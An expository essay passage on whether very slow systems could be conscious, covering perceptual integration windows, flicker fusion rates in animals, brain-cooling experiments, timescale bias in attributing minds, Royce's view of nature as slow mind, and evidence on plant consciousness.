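The longest of these times is more than 200 times the shortest, partly because the tasks measure different things. The click and flicker tasks measure how finely the senses divide time, while the moving lines measure how long the brain goes on combining information. A brain may register small differences in time while combining information over a much longer period, just as a daily newspaper can report the minute at which a fire started although it gathers its news over a whole day.

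The window's length also varies within a single kind of task. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* attributes the length to how much processing the brain has to do. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* describes a model in which the window lasts longer when noticeable stimuli follow one another without a break.

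In the hub example for Bennett's size formula, replacing the 20-millisecond window with one of 450 milliseconds would raise the maximum size from 0.2 metres to 4.5 metres. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to say which task measures the right window. The task with moving lines may measure a stage before consciousness, in which case 450 milliseconds is the wrong figure.

### Whether human consciousness is slow

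*Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* describes a well-known illusion in which two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places. People see a single dot that moves and changes colour halfway. The brain had no information about the second colour until the second dot appeared, so it must have filled in the change afterwards. Psychologists call such effects postdictive.

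Some researchers conclude from the longest postdictive effects that we become conscious of what we see only 350 to 450 milliseconds after it happens. They argue that if people had already consciously seen the first shifted line, a line shown 400 milliseconds later would come too late to change what they saw. If they are right, conscious vision is too slow to guide quick reactions, such as hitting a fast ball, and must have evolved for something else.

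István Aranyosi, in *Is consciousness slow?*, replies that these experiments deserve no special authority. Researchers can instead look for the brain activity that accompanies detecting a stimulus, and treat postdiction as a complication. Aranyosi argues that the postdictive method is at best as legitimate as this one, so there is no puzzle about what a slow consciousness is for. His argument doesn't prove that consciousness is fast. But if the two methods are equally good and give different delays, nobody can rely on the longer delay alone.

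In *Too slow to see?*, Arstila and Railo (2026) put the start of conscious perception at around 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, early enough to guide some behaviour. They object that the case for a longer delay relies on rare effects.

In *On the speed of conscious perception*, Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams object more generally that the length of time over which the brain combines information doesn't tell us when the experience happens. The brain might wait for all the information before producing an experience, or it might produce one early and then revise it, so that people remember only the revised version. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that no behaviour could distinguish these possibilities, because people would say and do the same things in both cases.

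Turner and colleagues mention evidence for both sides. People can judge whether a picture contains an animal in about 150 milliseconds, and can repeat a random string of vowels and consonants in about 200. But the brain seems to wait about 450 milliseconds before deciding whether a speech sound was a "b" or a "p", so the rest of the word can settle it. Turner and colleagues suggest that studying the brain circuits involved, and asking people how confident they are in what they saw, might eventually help decide between the two sides.

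We would learn little about slow minds from even a proven delay of 450 milliseconds, because the delay before an experience is different from the length of the experience. Light from a distant star may be a thousand years old when it reaches us, but our glimpse of the star lasts only a second. A uniformly slowed brain would lengthen both the delay and the experience by the same factor.

### Flicker across the animal kingdom

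Von Baer treated an animal's pulse as a clue to how much it experiences in an hour. Biologists now have a more direct measure of how fast an animal's eyes work, called the critical flicker fusion frequency, which is the lowest rate at which a flickering light looks steady. They measure it by training an animal to choose between a flickering light and a steady one, or by recording the electrical response of its retina.

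Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) collected these rates for 34 vertebrate species in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*. The rate was 14 flashes a second for the European eel, 45 for the great horned owl and 80 for the dog. Small animals and those with a fast metabolism tended to have higher rates, which fits von Baer's guess about rabbits and cattle. Species active in dim conditions had rates about 41 flashes a second lower than otherwise similar species active in bright ones, because eyes have to collect light for longer when it is dim.

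The trend with body size is hard to extend to cattle. In the statistical model, each extra 10 kilograms lowers the rate by about 2 flashes a second. For a 600-kilogram cow, that would subtract 120 and leave a rate below zero. The model also fails for some small birds. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* used it to predict rates of 95 to 97 for blue tits and two species of flycatcher, but in behavioural tests the birds could detect flicker at up to about 145 flashes a second.

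The range is much wider once invertebrates are included. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a systematic review, gives a low of 0.57 flashes a second for a giant land snail and a high of 300 to 500 for a beetle. The beetle's figure comes from a pit organ, and the researchers who measured it admitted it was inaccurate. In 2022 Lab Manager reported preliminary figures from a study Healy was working on, of 300 for blowflies and dragonflies, 65 for humans and 0.7 for the crown-of-thorns starfish. The University of Galway announced the finished study in February 2026 in *Fast paced lives demand faster vision*, which linked the differences to how animals move and hunt.

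There are good reasons to doubt that these rates measure felt time. If they did, the snail would be a slow mind, running about 110 times slower than a human. But the retina responds before any signal reaches the brain, and researchers often record its response in anaesthetised animals, which presumably feel nothing. *Temporal vision* also notes that many published rates lack adequate records of light level or temperature, both of which affect the result.

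Human experience also gives reason to doubt that flicker-fusion rate measures felt duration. A person's rate rises several-fold between dim and bright light, yet an hour in the sun doesn't feel several times as long as an hour at dusk. By itself, the rate mainly shows how much detail in time an animal can get from its eyes. It may be a clue to felt duration when other evidence from behaviour and the brain points the same way, which is how Rethink Priorities used it in estimating whether such differences matter morally.

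### Cooling a bird's song

The nearest thing to Suber's knob is a small electric cooler. A male zebra finch sings a motif that lasts half a second to a second and varies in length by only about 1 per cent between performances. Its syllables last about 100 milliseconds each, with finer detail that can change within 10 milliseconds. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) placed a cooler over a region called HVC on both sides of the brain and lowered its temperature by up to about 6.5 °C.

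All ten birds sang more slowly, and their motifs became 17 to 45 per cent longer. The songs slowed almost uniformly across timescales. For each degree of cooling, the detail within syllables stretched by about 2.9 per cent and the interval between the starts of motifs by about 3.2 per cent. The silent gaps between syllables stretched slightly more than the syllables did.

Long and Fee also cooled RA, the region to which HVC sends its signals, by as much as 10 °C. After allowing for some cold leaking into HVC, they found no effect on the song's timing. Cooling made RA cells fire their steady background pulses 2.5 times more slowly in anaesthetised birds, but the rapid bursts that HVC triggers in RA hardly changed. Each cell in HVC fires one burst of about six milliseconds per motif. Long and Fee suggest that each cell sets off the next, so cooling adds a small delay at every step.

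The song slowed down, but its sound hardly changed. The finches' pitch stayed roughly the same because their vocal organs were still warm, whereas a recording stretched by 45 per cent would drop in pitch by about half an octave. Cooling HVC therefore slows only that part of the system, and the song stays intact because HVC sets the pace for the other parts, which still run at their normal speed.

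When Long and Fee cooled HVC on only one side, the song slowed less than when they cooled both sides, and it stretched unevenly. Some parts stretched only with the left side cooled, and others only with the right. In canaries, *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that syllables stretched when HVC was cooled by up to 5 °C, but many broke into shorter pieces with further cooling. This resembles the rough running of Suber's engine.

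Small changes in speed also happen naturally. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* (Aronov and Fee, 2012) found that a male finch's brain warms when he sees a female, and that this warming largely explains why he sings faster to her than when alone. Few people would think the change in tempo makes him more or less conscious.

### Rats with a slow clock

Cooling part of the brain can also alter how an animal judges time. Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) trained rats to report whether the interval between two tones was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds, then warmed and cooled the striatum, a structure deep in the brain (*Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*). According to the Champalimaud Foundation, where the team worked, cooling stretched the pattern of activity in the striatum without disrupting it. Rats were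 more likely to call an interval short when the striatum was cooled, and long when it was warmed.

We would expect this if the rats judged time by how far the activity had progressed. When the striatum is cooled, less of the pattern has run by the time the second tone sounds. The rats made mistakes because the tones were still played at normal speed. If the experimenters could have slowed the tones and the whole rat equally, the rat should have answered correctly, like the slowed subject who still counts sixty ticks to the minute. The experiment also can't show whether the interval felt shorter to the rats, or whether they felt it at all.

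Changing a person's whole-body temperature affects more than their sense of time. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, the participants whose timing went wrong the most also became slowest at gathering evidence for their choices, possibly because the heat made it hard to concentrate.

### Why cold makes people unconscious

Cooling the whole body might be a better test of a minimum speed for consciousness. *Accidental hypothermia* describes a staging system in which people are conscious and shivering at a core temperature of 32 to 35 °C, have impaired consciousness between 28 and 32 °C, and are unconscious below 28 °C. These limits are rough because patients with the same temperature can be in very different states.

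Many of the body's chemical processes run two to three times more slowly after a drop of 10 °C, and 28 °C is 9 °C below normal body temperature. So people lose consciousness when much of their brain chemistry runs at between a third and a half of its usual speed. Someone who agrees with Ramezani might take this as the missing reason to think the minimum speed lies just below ours.

But the cold doesn't slow everything equally. When the temperature falls by 10 °C, many of the ion channels in a neuron's membrane open and close about three times more slowly, while the ions themselves drift only about 1.3 times more slowly. That changes the relative timing of events inside the cell. *Management of Severe Hypothermia* notes that the heart also slows severely. A chilled brain is therefore poorly coordinated, and its blood supply is failing. Either problem could explain the loss of consciousness,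 even if consciousness requires no minimum speed.

Some nervous systems cope with cold much better. In 2010 Lamont Tang and colleagues studied the rhythm that drives part of a crab's stomach. As the temperature rose from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm sped up almost fourfold, but its neurons kept firing at the same points in each cycle. Crabs live in water whose temperature varies, so evolution has probably favoured cells whose processes change speed together. The crab's rhythm comes closer to uniform slowing than anything in a chilled human, although nobody would expect those few neurons to be conscious.

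Doctors can also stop a human brain's activity and restart it. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18 °C, which usually stops the brain's electrical activity, and then temporarily stop the circulation. Patients generally wake with their memories intact, so a person can survive such a pause. But because the patients are also under anaesthetic, we can't tell from these cases whether an experience interrupted partway through would resume.

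### Brains that work together and brains that don't

If poor coordination explains why cold people lose consciousness, other unconscious brains should also be poorly coordinated, and brains should be more coordinated when people see something than when they miss it. In 2007 Lucia Melloni and colleagues briefly showed people words between masks that left some words visible and others invisible. Both kinds of word increased fast local rhythms in the brain, but only the visible words made these rhythms synchronise for a short time between widely separated areas. Bennett uses results like this to support Chord.

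Later work has made the link less clear. In 2009 Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients and also found more long-distance synchrony for visible words, but it came later and in a slower rhythm. Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues had shown in 2008 that tiny eye movements can produce signals at the scalp that look like fast brain rhythms, which cast doubt on many earlier recordings. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration, tested predictions of integrated information theory and a rival theory on 256 people. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain while people looked at a picture, but the consortium did not find it.

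Synchrony can't be enough for consciousness, because neurons across much of the brain fire together during a generalised epileptic seizure, when the person is unconscious. The experiments don't show whether brief synchrony between distant areas helps people become conscious of a word or follows from their noticing it and getting ready to report it.

The evidence from magnetic pulses is stronger, because the experimenters act on the brain instead of only watching it. In 2005 Marcello Massimini and colleagues held a magnetic coil against people's heads, stimulated a small area of cortex and recorded the response across the scalp. When people were awake, activity spread to areas several centimetres away and kept changing for about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep, the first response was larger, but it died out quickly and stayed near where it began.

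In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues turned this difference into a score. They represented the response as a pattern of ones and zeros and measured how far a computer could compress it. Responses that stay in one place or are the same everywhere compress well, while those that spread and differ from area to area don't. Awake people scored between 0.44 and 0.67, while people in deep sleep or under several anaesthetics scored between 0.12 and 0.31.

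The score depends on the variety of the response, not its speed. A brain slowed a millionfold would give the same pattern over about three and a half days instead of 300 milliseconds, if the pulse were slowed by the same factor. But if a doctor used ordinary equipment and stopped recording after 300 milliseconds, the pattern would barely have begun, and the brain would look deeply unconscious.

No experiment on living tissue is likely to test slowing on that scale. Cooling stretched the finches' song by less than half, and the crab's rhythm varied about fourfold. Even if everything in a human brain slowed threefold for every 10 °C of cooling, a thousandfold slowing would require a temperature of about −26 °C, and the brain would freeze well above that. These experiments show how brains like ours keep time near their normal speed, but they can't establish a minimum speed for every possible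 mind.

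## Experiments on how speed changes the minds people see

Timescale bias is people's tendency to see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in things that move faster or slower. Dennett suggested in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that people might judge minds this way, and Morewedge, Preston and Wegner tested the idea in four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007).

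### Animals, robots, walkers and a blob

The first study used familiar things that are naturally slow or fast. Each of 240 students and pedestrians rated ten or eleven of 22 kinds of thing, including sloths, wolves, houseflies, vines and rocks. For each kind, they marked one 115-millimetre line to show how fast it moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. Humans averaged 68 for movement and 108 for mind, while rocks averaged 13 and 6. The Venus flytrap, which snaps shut on insects, scored higher than the sunflower and the vine on both lines.

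Participants tended to see more mind in things whose speed was closer to the speed they gave to humans. In the three groups of participants, the average correlation between distance from human speed and mind was between −0.44 and −0.63. Mind ratings also rose and then fell with speed among animals alone, so the pattern doesn't depend on including plants and rocks, which are slow and have no brains. An animal's brain weight didn't predict its rating. Leaving out pets and farm animals made no difference.

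These comparisons can't separate speed from everything else people know about an animal. Someone who sees less mind in a turtle than in a wolf may be thinking of how wolves hunt together. Morewedge and colleagues therefore showed 63 students films of robots, plastic toys and an animated rectangle that seemed to follow a circle, and changed the playback speed. The medium version matched the rhythm of human walking, the slow version ran at 7 to 45 per cent of that speed, and the fast version ran at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. Students rated how conscious and intelligent each target seemed, how much it seemed to think about its action and how intentional the action looked. They gave the highest ratings at the medium speed.

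Because the same targets appeared at every speed, beliefs about particular robots can't explain this. But the slow films lasted 88 seconds on average and the fast ones only 3, and some of the slow films were jerky because they showed only one frame a second. To avoid the jerkiness, Morewedge and colleagues filmed people who actually walked at different speeds along a city street. The average walkers moved at 1.35 metres a second, the slow ones at about half that speed and the fast ones at about one and a half times that speed. The 49 students who watched gave the average walkers the highest ratings. The result held even for the first walker each student saw, so it didn't depend on comparing walkers.

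The street films still differed in length. In the last study, 94 students watched a 35-second animation of a purple blob eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people behind it moved at its speed, a third as fast, or 3.3 times as fast. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people matched its speed. Neither the length of the film nor the difficulty of following the blob's movements can explain this result.

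| Targets | What varied | Participants | Share of variation in mind ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar animals | natural speed | 240 | 37% |
| Robots, toys and a rectangle | playback speed | 63 | 13% |
| People on a street | actual walking speed | 49 | 30% |
| Purple blob | speed of the people behind it | 94 | 4% |

The last column shows how much of the variation follows a hump shape with its peak near human speed. The figures aren't fully comparable. The animal figure covers differences between average ratings. The robot and walker figures exclude variation due to some students giving higher ratings than others, which makes the effect look larger. If we count only each student's rating of the first walker, speed accounts for 18 per cent of the variation.

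The blob experiment provides the best-controlled evidence but also the weakest. If the speed of the cartoon people made no difference, a result this strong would still occur about 5 per cent of the time. The speeded-up people were meant to make the blob look slow, but in a pilot, 32 other viewers rated them barely faster than the medium ones, at 4.10 against 3.91 on a seven-point scale. If viewers hardly noticed the difference, it is unclear why they would see less mind in the blob.

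The studies also differ in which speed got the lowest ratings: the slowest among the walkers, but the fastest among the robots and toys. Morewedge and colleagues suggested that the fastest robots might have looked automated, or that the difference might come from the particular speeds they chose. Either way, the robots are more like a slow machine than the walkers are, and their results give less reason than the walkers' to expect a strong prejudice against slow machines.

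### Is it similarity or strangeness?

Morewedge and colleagues proposed that people look for minds where doing so is useful. Guessing the intentions of something is of little use if it is too fast to escape, or so slow that anyone can walk round it. We can also learn more easily by copying someone who acts at a speed we can manage. They added that people generally see more mind in others who resemble themselves, which could strengthen the bias.

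*Attributing Mind to Others* (Zhuzha, 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Union College, New York, tested the explanation from similarity, which predicts that brisk walkers will see the most mind in other brisk walkers because people judge others by comparison with themselves. Zhuzha secretly timed each participant walking down the hall to drop a questionnaire in a box. The participants then watched films of someone walking at 3.9, 4.7 or 5.7 kilometres an hour and rated the walker's capacity for mental states such as memory, pride and pain.

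A close match between the participant's speed and the walker's didn't affect how much mind the participant saw in the walker, or even make the walker seem more similar to the participant. There was also no timescale bias to explain, since the 64 people in the analysis gave the slow and medium walkers an average rating of 5.08 and the fast ones 5.14, on a seven-point scale.

Zhuzha deliberately used only speeds that people normally see. In the original films, the slow actors walked at 1.7 to 2.4 kilometres an hour and the fast ones at 7.3 to 8.0, while most people choose to walk at 2.5 to 6. Zhuzha's street was also empty, whereas the original actors stood out against the ordinary pedestrians around them. An adult walking along a busy pavement at 1.7 kilometres an hour may look ill, drunk or lost. So the original result may have come from how strange the walkers looked, and there may be no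 bias between one ordinary speed and another.

The thesis tested too few people to rule out a weak bias. With 64 participants, it had about a nine in ten chance of detecting an effect as large as the first walker's 18 per cent, but only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the blob's. It also changed the speeds and the surroundings together, so we can't tell which change mattered. The long questionnaires could have tired participants and affected their later ratings, but they rated the first walker before this could happen.

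Unfamiliarity could also explain the robot results, though less obviously. The students didn't know how fast those robots usually moved, but they would have known roughly how fast people run, jump and hammer in a nail, which is what the robots did. For the blob, pilot viewers thought the cartoon people moved equally normally in all three versions, which counts against the idea that one version just looked odd.

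### A preference for average walkers

In Zhuzha's results, participants who liked a walker more, or felt more similar to the walker, also tended to see more mind. This suggests another possible explanation, the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone improves people's judgements of unrelated traits, as when attractive people get better marks for their writing. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) asked whether people simply prefer those who walk at an average speed. Preston had also worked on the original studies.

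The researchers reused the original street films and asked about bad traits as well as good ones. Scheming takes thought just as planning does, so if people see more mind in average-speed walkers, they should rate those walkers higher on both kinds of trait. If people just like those walkers better, they should rate them higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. In a pilot, 51 students rated how capable each walker was of 11 things, such as paying attention, deceiving and feeling pleasure. In the main study, 96 students rated each walker on 16 traits, such as cleverness, loyalty and jealousy.

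| Average rating out of 7 | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good traits, pilot | 4.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Bad traits, pilot | 4.67 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Good traits, main study | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Bad traits, main study | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| "Conscious", pilot | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| "Feels pain", pilot | 5.06 | 4.86 | 4.82 |

The ratings fit the halo explanation. In the main study, the average of the good and bad trait ratings was between 4.2 and 4.3 for all three walkers, so students don't seem to have credited the average-speed walker with more mind overall. Students also said how positive they felt about each walker. Those feelings accounted for about 63 per cent of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22 per cent of the link between unusual speed and good traits, so something other than liking must explain most of the link with good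 traits.

The main study has a weakness as a test of how much mind people see, because a student who says that a walker isn't jealous is describing his character and may still think he is capable of jealousy. The pilot did ask about capacities, but it had only three bad traits, one of which was feeling pain, and students' answers on the three weren't closely correlated.

The last two rows of the table matter most for slow minds. The slow walkers moved at about a third of the average walkers' pace, yet students thought them almost exactly as conscious as the average walkers and, if anything, slightly more capable of feeling pain. So the original street result, which came from questions about competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind, may have had little to do with consciousness.

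But people already know that pedestrians are conscious, and this could easily outweigh anything their speed suggests. People have no such knowledge about robots or blobs. Morewedge and colleagues did ask about consciousness in those studies, but they averaged the answers with ratings of intelligence, thought and intention. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers and accepted that their explanation might not extend to anything else.

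### When slowness suggests thought

Slowness sometimes makes people see more mind. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. Viewers thought an action was more intentional when they saw it in slow motion than others did at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, reminding viewers how much time had actually passed weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

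This is consistent with the results for slow robots. Viewers of the murder footage already knew the man had a mind and only had to judge whether he meant to do what he did, whereas viewers of a robot had to decide whether it had a mind at all.

In two recent studies, people judged machines to be more thoughtful or intelligent when they paused longer before acting. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people who waited 9 to 20 seconds for a chatbot's answer thought it more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds. The length of the wait accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in these ratings. People found the answers most useful after 9 seconds, which suggests that longer delays don't keep helping. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched a robot arm pick something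 up. They thought it more intelligent when it paused for longer before lifting, but more alive when it withdrew faster. The sample is too small for much confidence in either result.

Experiments on robot movement often change speed along with other features of the motion. In *Paths of Perception*, Nikolovska reports that people's views of three robots depended on how the robots moved, not on how they looked. She then adjusted the movements of one robot, Pepper, to match people's stated preferences, and early ratings suggest that this made it seem more alive. Because she adjusted distance and direction of approach as well as speed, we can't tell how much speed contributed.

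A uniformly slowed mind would deliberate no more over an answer that took five weeks than the same mind at its original speed would over one that took three seconds. People would be wrong to credit it with weeks of reflection, or to conclude from its slowness that there was no mind there.

### What the bias would mean for slow minds

Suppose that timescale bias is real and applies to consciousness. Our reluctance to believe that slow things are conscious would then be weak evidence that they aren't. A reaction is good evidence only if we would be much less likely to have it in the opposite case. In symbols, with "reject" meaning that people judge a thing to have no mind,

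odds of a mind after = odds before × P(reject | mind) / P(reject | no mind)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten things of some kind has a mind. At human speed, people say "no mind" for 10 per cent of the things that have minds and 90 per cent of those that don't. If they say it of a particular thing, the chance that it has a mind falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Now suppose that for slow things, they say "no mind" for 90 per cent of those with minds and 95 per cent of those without. Their answer then lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent, because they say "no mind" for most slow things whether or not they have minds.

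The calculation never raises the chance above 10 per cent. Learning that people are biased against slow things removes a reason to deny that a glacier is conscious, without giving us any reason to think it is. A doubter can still point out that a glacier has nothing like a nervous system.

A bias can also happen to give the right answer. Most of the slow things people meet are plants and rocks, which have no brains, so "slow things have no minds" may be a good rule of thumb. In the same way, a person who assumes that parked cars are empty will usually be right, although being parked isn't what makes them empty. We can check a parked car by looking through the window, but we have no similar way to check a slow system. The rule's success with rocks isn't evidence about a slowed human brain.

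The blob itself stayed the same while the cartoon people behind it sped up. If people see less mind in the blob only because of that change in the background, that part of their judgement can't be based on anything in the blob. The animal ratings don't support the same conclusion, because sloths and wolves differ in many ways besides speed that might matter. The blob study is therefore the best evidence that the bias causes mistakes, but it also found the smallest effect, so it would be worth repeating with many more participants.

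Even if the bias were well established, applying it to the slow minds philosophers discuss would mean extrapolating far beyond the speeds tested. The slowest robot film ran about 14 times slower than the medium version. A pedestrian slowed a millionfold would advance about 12 centimetres a day and would look like a statue. People who saw no mind there might be failing to notice any movement, as von Baer's philosopher fails to notice that cattle move. Speeding up a film could correct that mistake, and Morewedge and colleagues suggest that time-lapse footage might make a plant seem to want sunlight.

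It is unclear whether timescale bias affects readers of thought experiments, since they don't watch anything. If it does, that would support Suber's suspicion that the Chinese room persuades people partly because it is slow. Zhuzha's thesis contains slight evidence that imagined speed works differently from speed on film. The speed of filmed walkers made no difference to how much mind participants attributed to them. But when she asked about a typical slow walker and a typical fast one, participants rated the fast one about a third of a point higher on mind, perhaps because they pictured an energetic student and a lazy one.

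A more direct test would describe the Chinese room to several groups of readers, changing only whether its replies take a second, a day or a century. Each reader would say whether anything in the room understands Chinese and, separately, whether anything besides the man is conscious. If the answers were the same in every group, slowness would probably not be what persuades people that the room has no mind, even if speed affects how they judge walkers.

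## Plants, colonies, nations and planets as candidate slow minds

None of the existing systems proposed as slow minds is a slowed copy of a brain. The broadest proposal covers almost all of nature. Josiah Royce (1895), in *Self-consciousness, Social Consciousness and Nature. II*, argued that people have no right to call nature dead, only "uncommunicative". He suggested that rivers and solar systems might be outward signs of minds whose experience unfolds at a very different rate from ours. He thought that each house or table is part of some conscious process, but not that it has a mind of its own.

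### Royce's argument from the present moment

Royce's argument relied on what he called the apperceptive span, the stretch of time a being takes in at once, which is close to James's specious present.

1. A being is conscious only if it notices some change within a single present moment.
2. Changes that are much too fast or too slow for that moment escape it.
3. The length of the human moment is arbitrary. Another being's moment could last a millionth of a second or a million years.
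4. A being with a million-year moment could notice changes that look to us like permanence or endless repetition.
5. So nature's apparent stillness doesn't show that it is unconscious.

In *The Moment of Meaning*, Peltz (2007) explains the second step with four beings who watch the same four processes. Each being understands only the process whose rate suits its own span, much as von Baer's fast people couldn't see grass grow.

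In *The Interpretation of Nature*, a lecture in his book *The World and the Individual*, Royce imagined a being that experiences the wearing away of the Niagara gorge as we experience a musical phrase. The falls have retreated about 11 kilometres in roughly 12,000 years. If a phrase lasts four seconds, this being is about 95 billion times slower than a person, and a conscious moment that lasts 0.1 seconds for us would last about 300 years for it.

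The third step is the weakest. The length of the human moment can't change on its own, because something in the brain has to keep the first note of a phrase available until the last one arrives. A mind that heard Niagara as a phrase would need something that did the same for 12,000 years. The gorge records where the falls used to be, but nothing in the river compares the old position with the new one.

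Royce also raised a good objection to his own view. People become less conscious of an action as it turns into routine. A young man twirls his new moustache with pride, but after a few years he does it without noticing. In one reported case, a man knocked senseless in the street went on twirling his moustache on the way to hospital. The tides and seasons are far more regular than any human habit, so they seem especially unlikely to be conscious.

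Royce answered that the tides and seasons are regular only over short periods. Tidal friction gradually slows the Earth's rotation, and the planets' orbits drift. A general changes his routine within minutes when a battle turns against him, while a solar system may take millions of years to change its own. Royce thought both were adjusting to their surroundings and differed only in how long they took.

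A general changes his plan in order to win, and if the new plan fails he will try another. The Earth's rotation, by contrast, slows because of friction, and no one has identified an aim that the slowing serves. If we compressed a billion years of it into a minute of film, we would see a spinning ball losing speed.

### What could count against Royce

Even if the argument from the present moment succeeds, it only removes a reason for thinking that nature is unconscious. Royce's positive argument relied on the continuity between people and the rest of nature. In *Self-consciousness, Social Consciousness and Nature. I*, he claimed that we get our idea of a real thing outside ourselves from other people, whom we know as conscious beings. Their bodies are continuous with the food they eat, the air they breathe and the ancestors they evolved from. He reasoned that if their movements express an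 inner life, the rest of nature must have one too.

Royce admitted that no argument from continuity has absolute force, and this one has very little. A fertilised egg gradually develops into a person who speaks French, but nobody concludes that the egg speaks French at a different rate.

In the lecture he added four likenesses between mind and matter. Both change irreversibly, have parts that influence other parts, fall into rhythms or habits, and take part in evolution. The first three are too common to help his case. Any machine that gives off heat changes irreversibly, and a pendulum has a rhythm. The fourth repeats the argument from continuity.

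A very slow mind would look to us like fixed routine, but we would see the same routine if there were no slow minds. Records of the distant past, such as layers of rock or ice, would be better evidence. They might show that a system went through the same disturbance twice and responded better the second time because of what happened the first time. A long record with no sign of this would count against that particular system being a mind.

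It wouldn't have changed Royce's general view. He wrote that his hypothesis stands or falls with his wider philosophy, in which nothing exists independently of mind, and he regarded only the details as open to correction. Someone who doesn't share that philosophy can accept that the hypothesis is possible but has no particular reason to believe it.

One detail of Royce's proposal is hard to reconcile with the age of the Earth. He suggested that a region of inorganic matter might be the sign of a fellow creature that takes a billion years to complete one moment. If the Earth were such a creature, it would have completed only four moments in its roughly 4.5 billion years. Even if each felt as long as James's maximum of 12 seconds, the Earth would have had less than a minute of experience. Royce thought such beings might equal or surpass us in reason, will and the pursuit of ideals, but this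 one would hardly have had time to form an ideal. He couldn't have known this, because nobody had yet measured the Earth's age reliably.

Particular systems might give evidence of slow minds even if nature in general doesn't. We can examine each one by imagining it running at the speed of a brain. If it would then have everything a brain seems to need to be conscious, we may have overlooked a mind because it was slow. But slowness isn't the main obstacle if the system would still lack feedback, memory or close integration between its parts.

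### Plants

Some plant processes are fast. A Venus flytrap can close in about a tenth of a second. Plants also produce action potentials, brief electrical pulses that travel from cell to cell. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) gives their speed as 4 to 60 centimetres a second, compared with 0.5 to 100 metres a second in animals. Burns and other injuries set off a slower signal called a variation potential, which moves about a millimetre a second and lasts more than five minutes.

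The tip of a climbing bean circles as it grows, usually about once every hour or two. In a time-lapse film that squeezes a day into a minute, a two-hour circle takes five seconds. In 2020 the philosopher Paco Calvo and his colleagues used such films to compare beans that had a pole nearby with beans that didn't, and found that the two groups' tips moved differently. Calvo has argued that plants anticipate what lies ahead and may be conscious.

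Time-lapse film can show that a plant moves, but not why. Timescale bias alone could make a bean look as if it is reaching for a pole, since frost spreading across a window also looks purposeful when sped up.

Mallatt and colleagues argue that plants only follow trails of light, touch or chemicals. They contrast this with an experiment in which jumping spiders at the top of a cylinder could see two perches, one with prey on it. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down, lose sight of the prey, and choose between two winding paths. The prey was sealed in plastic, so the spiders could not follow its smell. They chose the right path significantly more often than the wrong one, usually two to four times as often, which suggests that they had planned a route and remembered it.

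This test would be equally fair to a slow subject. Someone could let a bean plant detect a pole, then remove the pole and every trace of it, and wait a few days to see whether the plant still grew towards where the pole had been. According to Mallatt and colleagues, no plant experiment up to 2020 had removed such traces.

They point out that variation potentials, a type of electrical signal in plants, are far slower than the nerve signals that lead to pain in people, and that a plant can produce a new one only every ten minutes to several hours. Neither fact rules out a slow mind. A nerve pulse lasts about a millisecond and a fast neuron can fire again a few milliseconds later. At its quickest, the plant's signal has a similar ratio of pulse length to wait. Their stronger argument is that variation potentials fade with distance and can't travel from one end of a plant to the other, which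 would still be true if the whole plant ran a thousand times faster.

Plants' apparent lack of feedback is a bigger difficulty. Researchers who study animal consciousness mostly agree that it depends on neurons signalling back and forth. Mallatt and colleagues report that researchers have recorded electrical signals going forward through plants but have never found return signals. They acknowledge one loop, in which the shoots and roots of legumes exchange signals to regulate how many nitrogen-fixing nodules form on the roots, but they set it aside because most of its steps are chemical. If a mind can be slow and made of unusual materials, being mostly chemical isn't a good reason to exclude the loop. A better reason is that it regulates only one thing, much as a thermostat does.

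Calvo and colleagues have suggested that the phloem, the network of tubes that carries sugar, might also assess signals and store memories. But seedlings and growing tips show most of the behaviour that is supposed to indicate consciousness, and they don't yet have cross-links between these tubes. So the behaviour of seedlings isn't evidence that the network does these things, even if it does them in older plants.

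Other researchers have looked for a plant's command centre in a zone near the root tip. In maize, growth moves all the cells out of this zone about every 4.7 hours. Mallatt and colleagues think this leaves no time for a stable network to form. Speeding up the root's growth a thousand times would make no difference here either, because the cells would then be gone in 17 seconds. A defender of the command centre idea could reply that a pattern can outlast the cells that carry it, as a whirlpool persists while water flows through it, but would have to find such a pattern.

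Plants might also form memories by association. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate the breeze from a fan with light. Kasey Markel later repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. Even a successful repetition would be weak evidence that plants are conscious, because a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can also learn to associate one stimulus with another.

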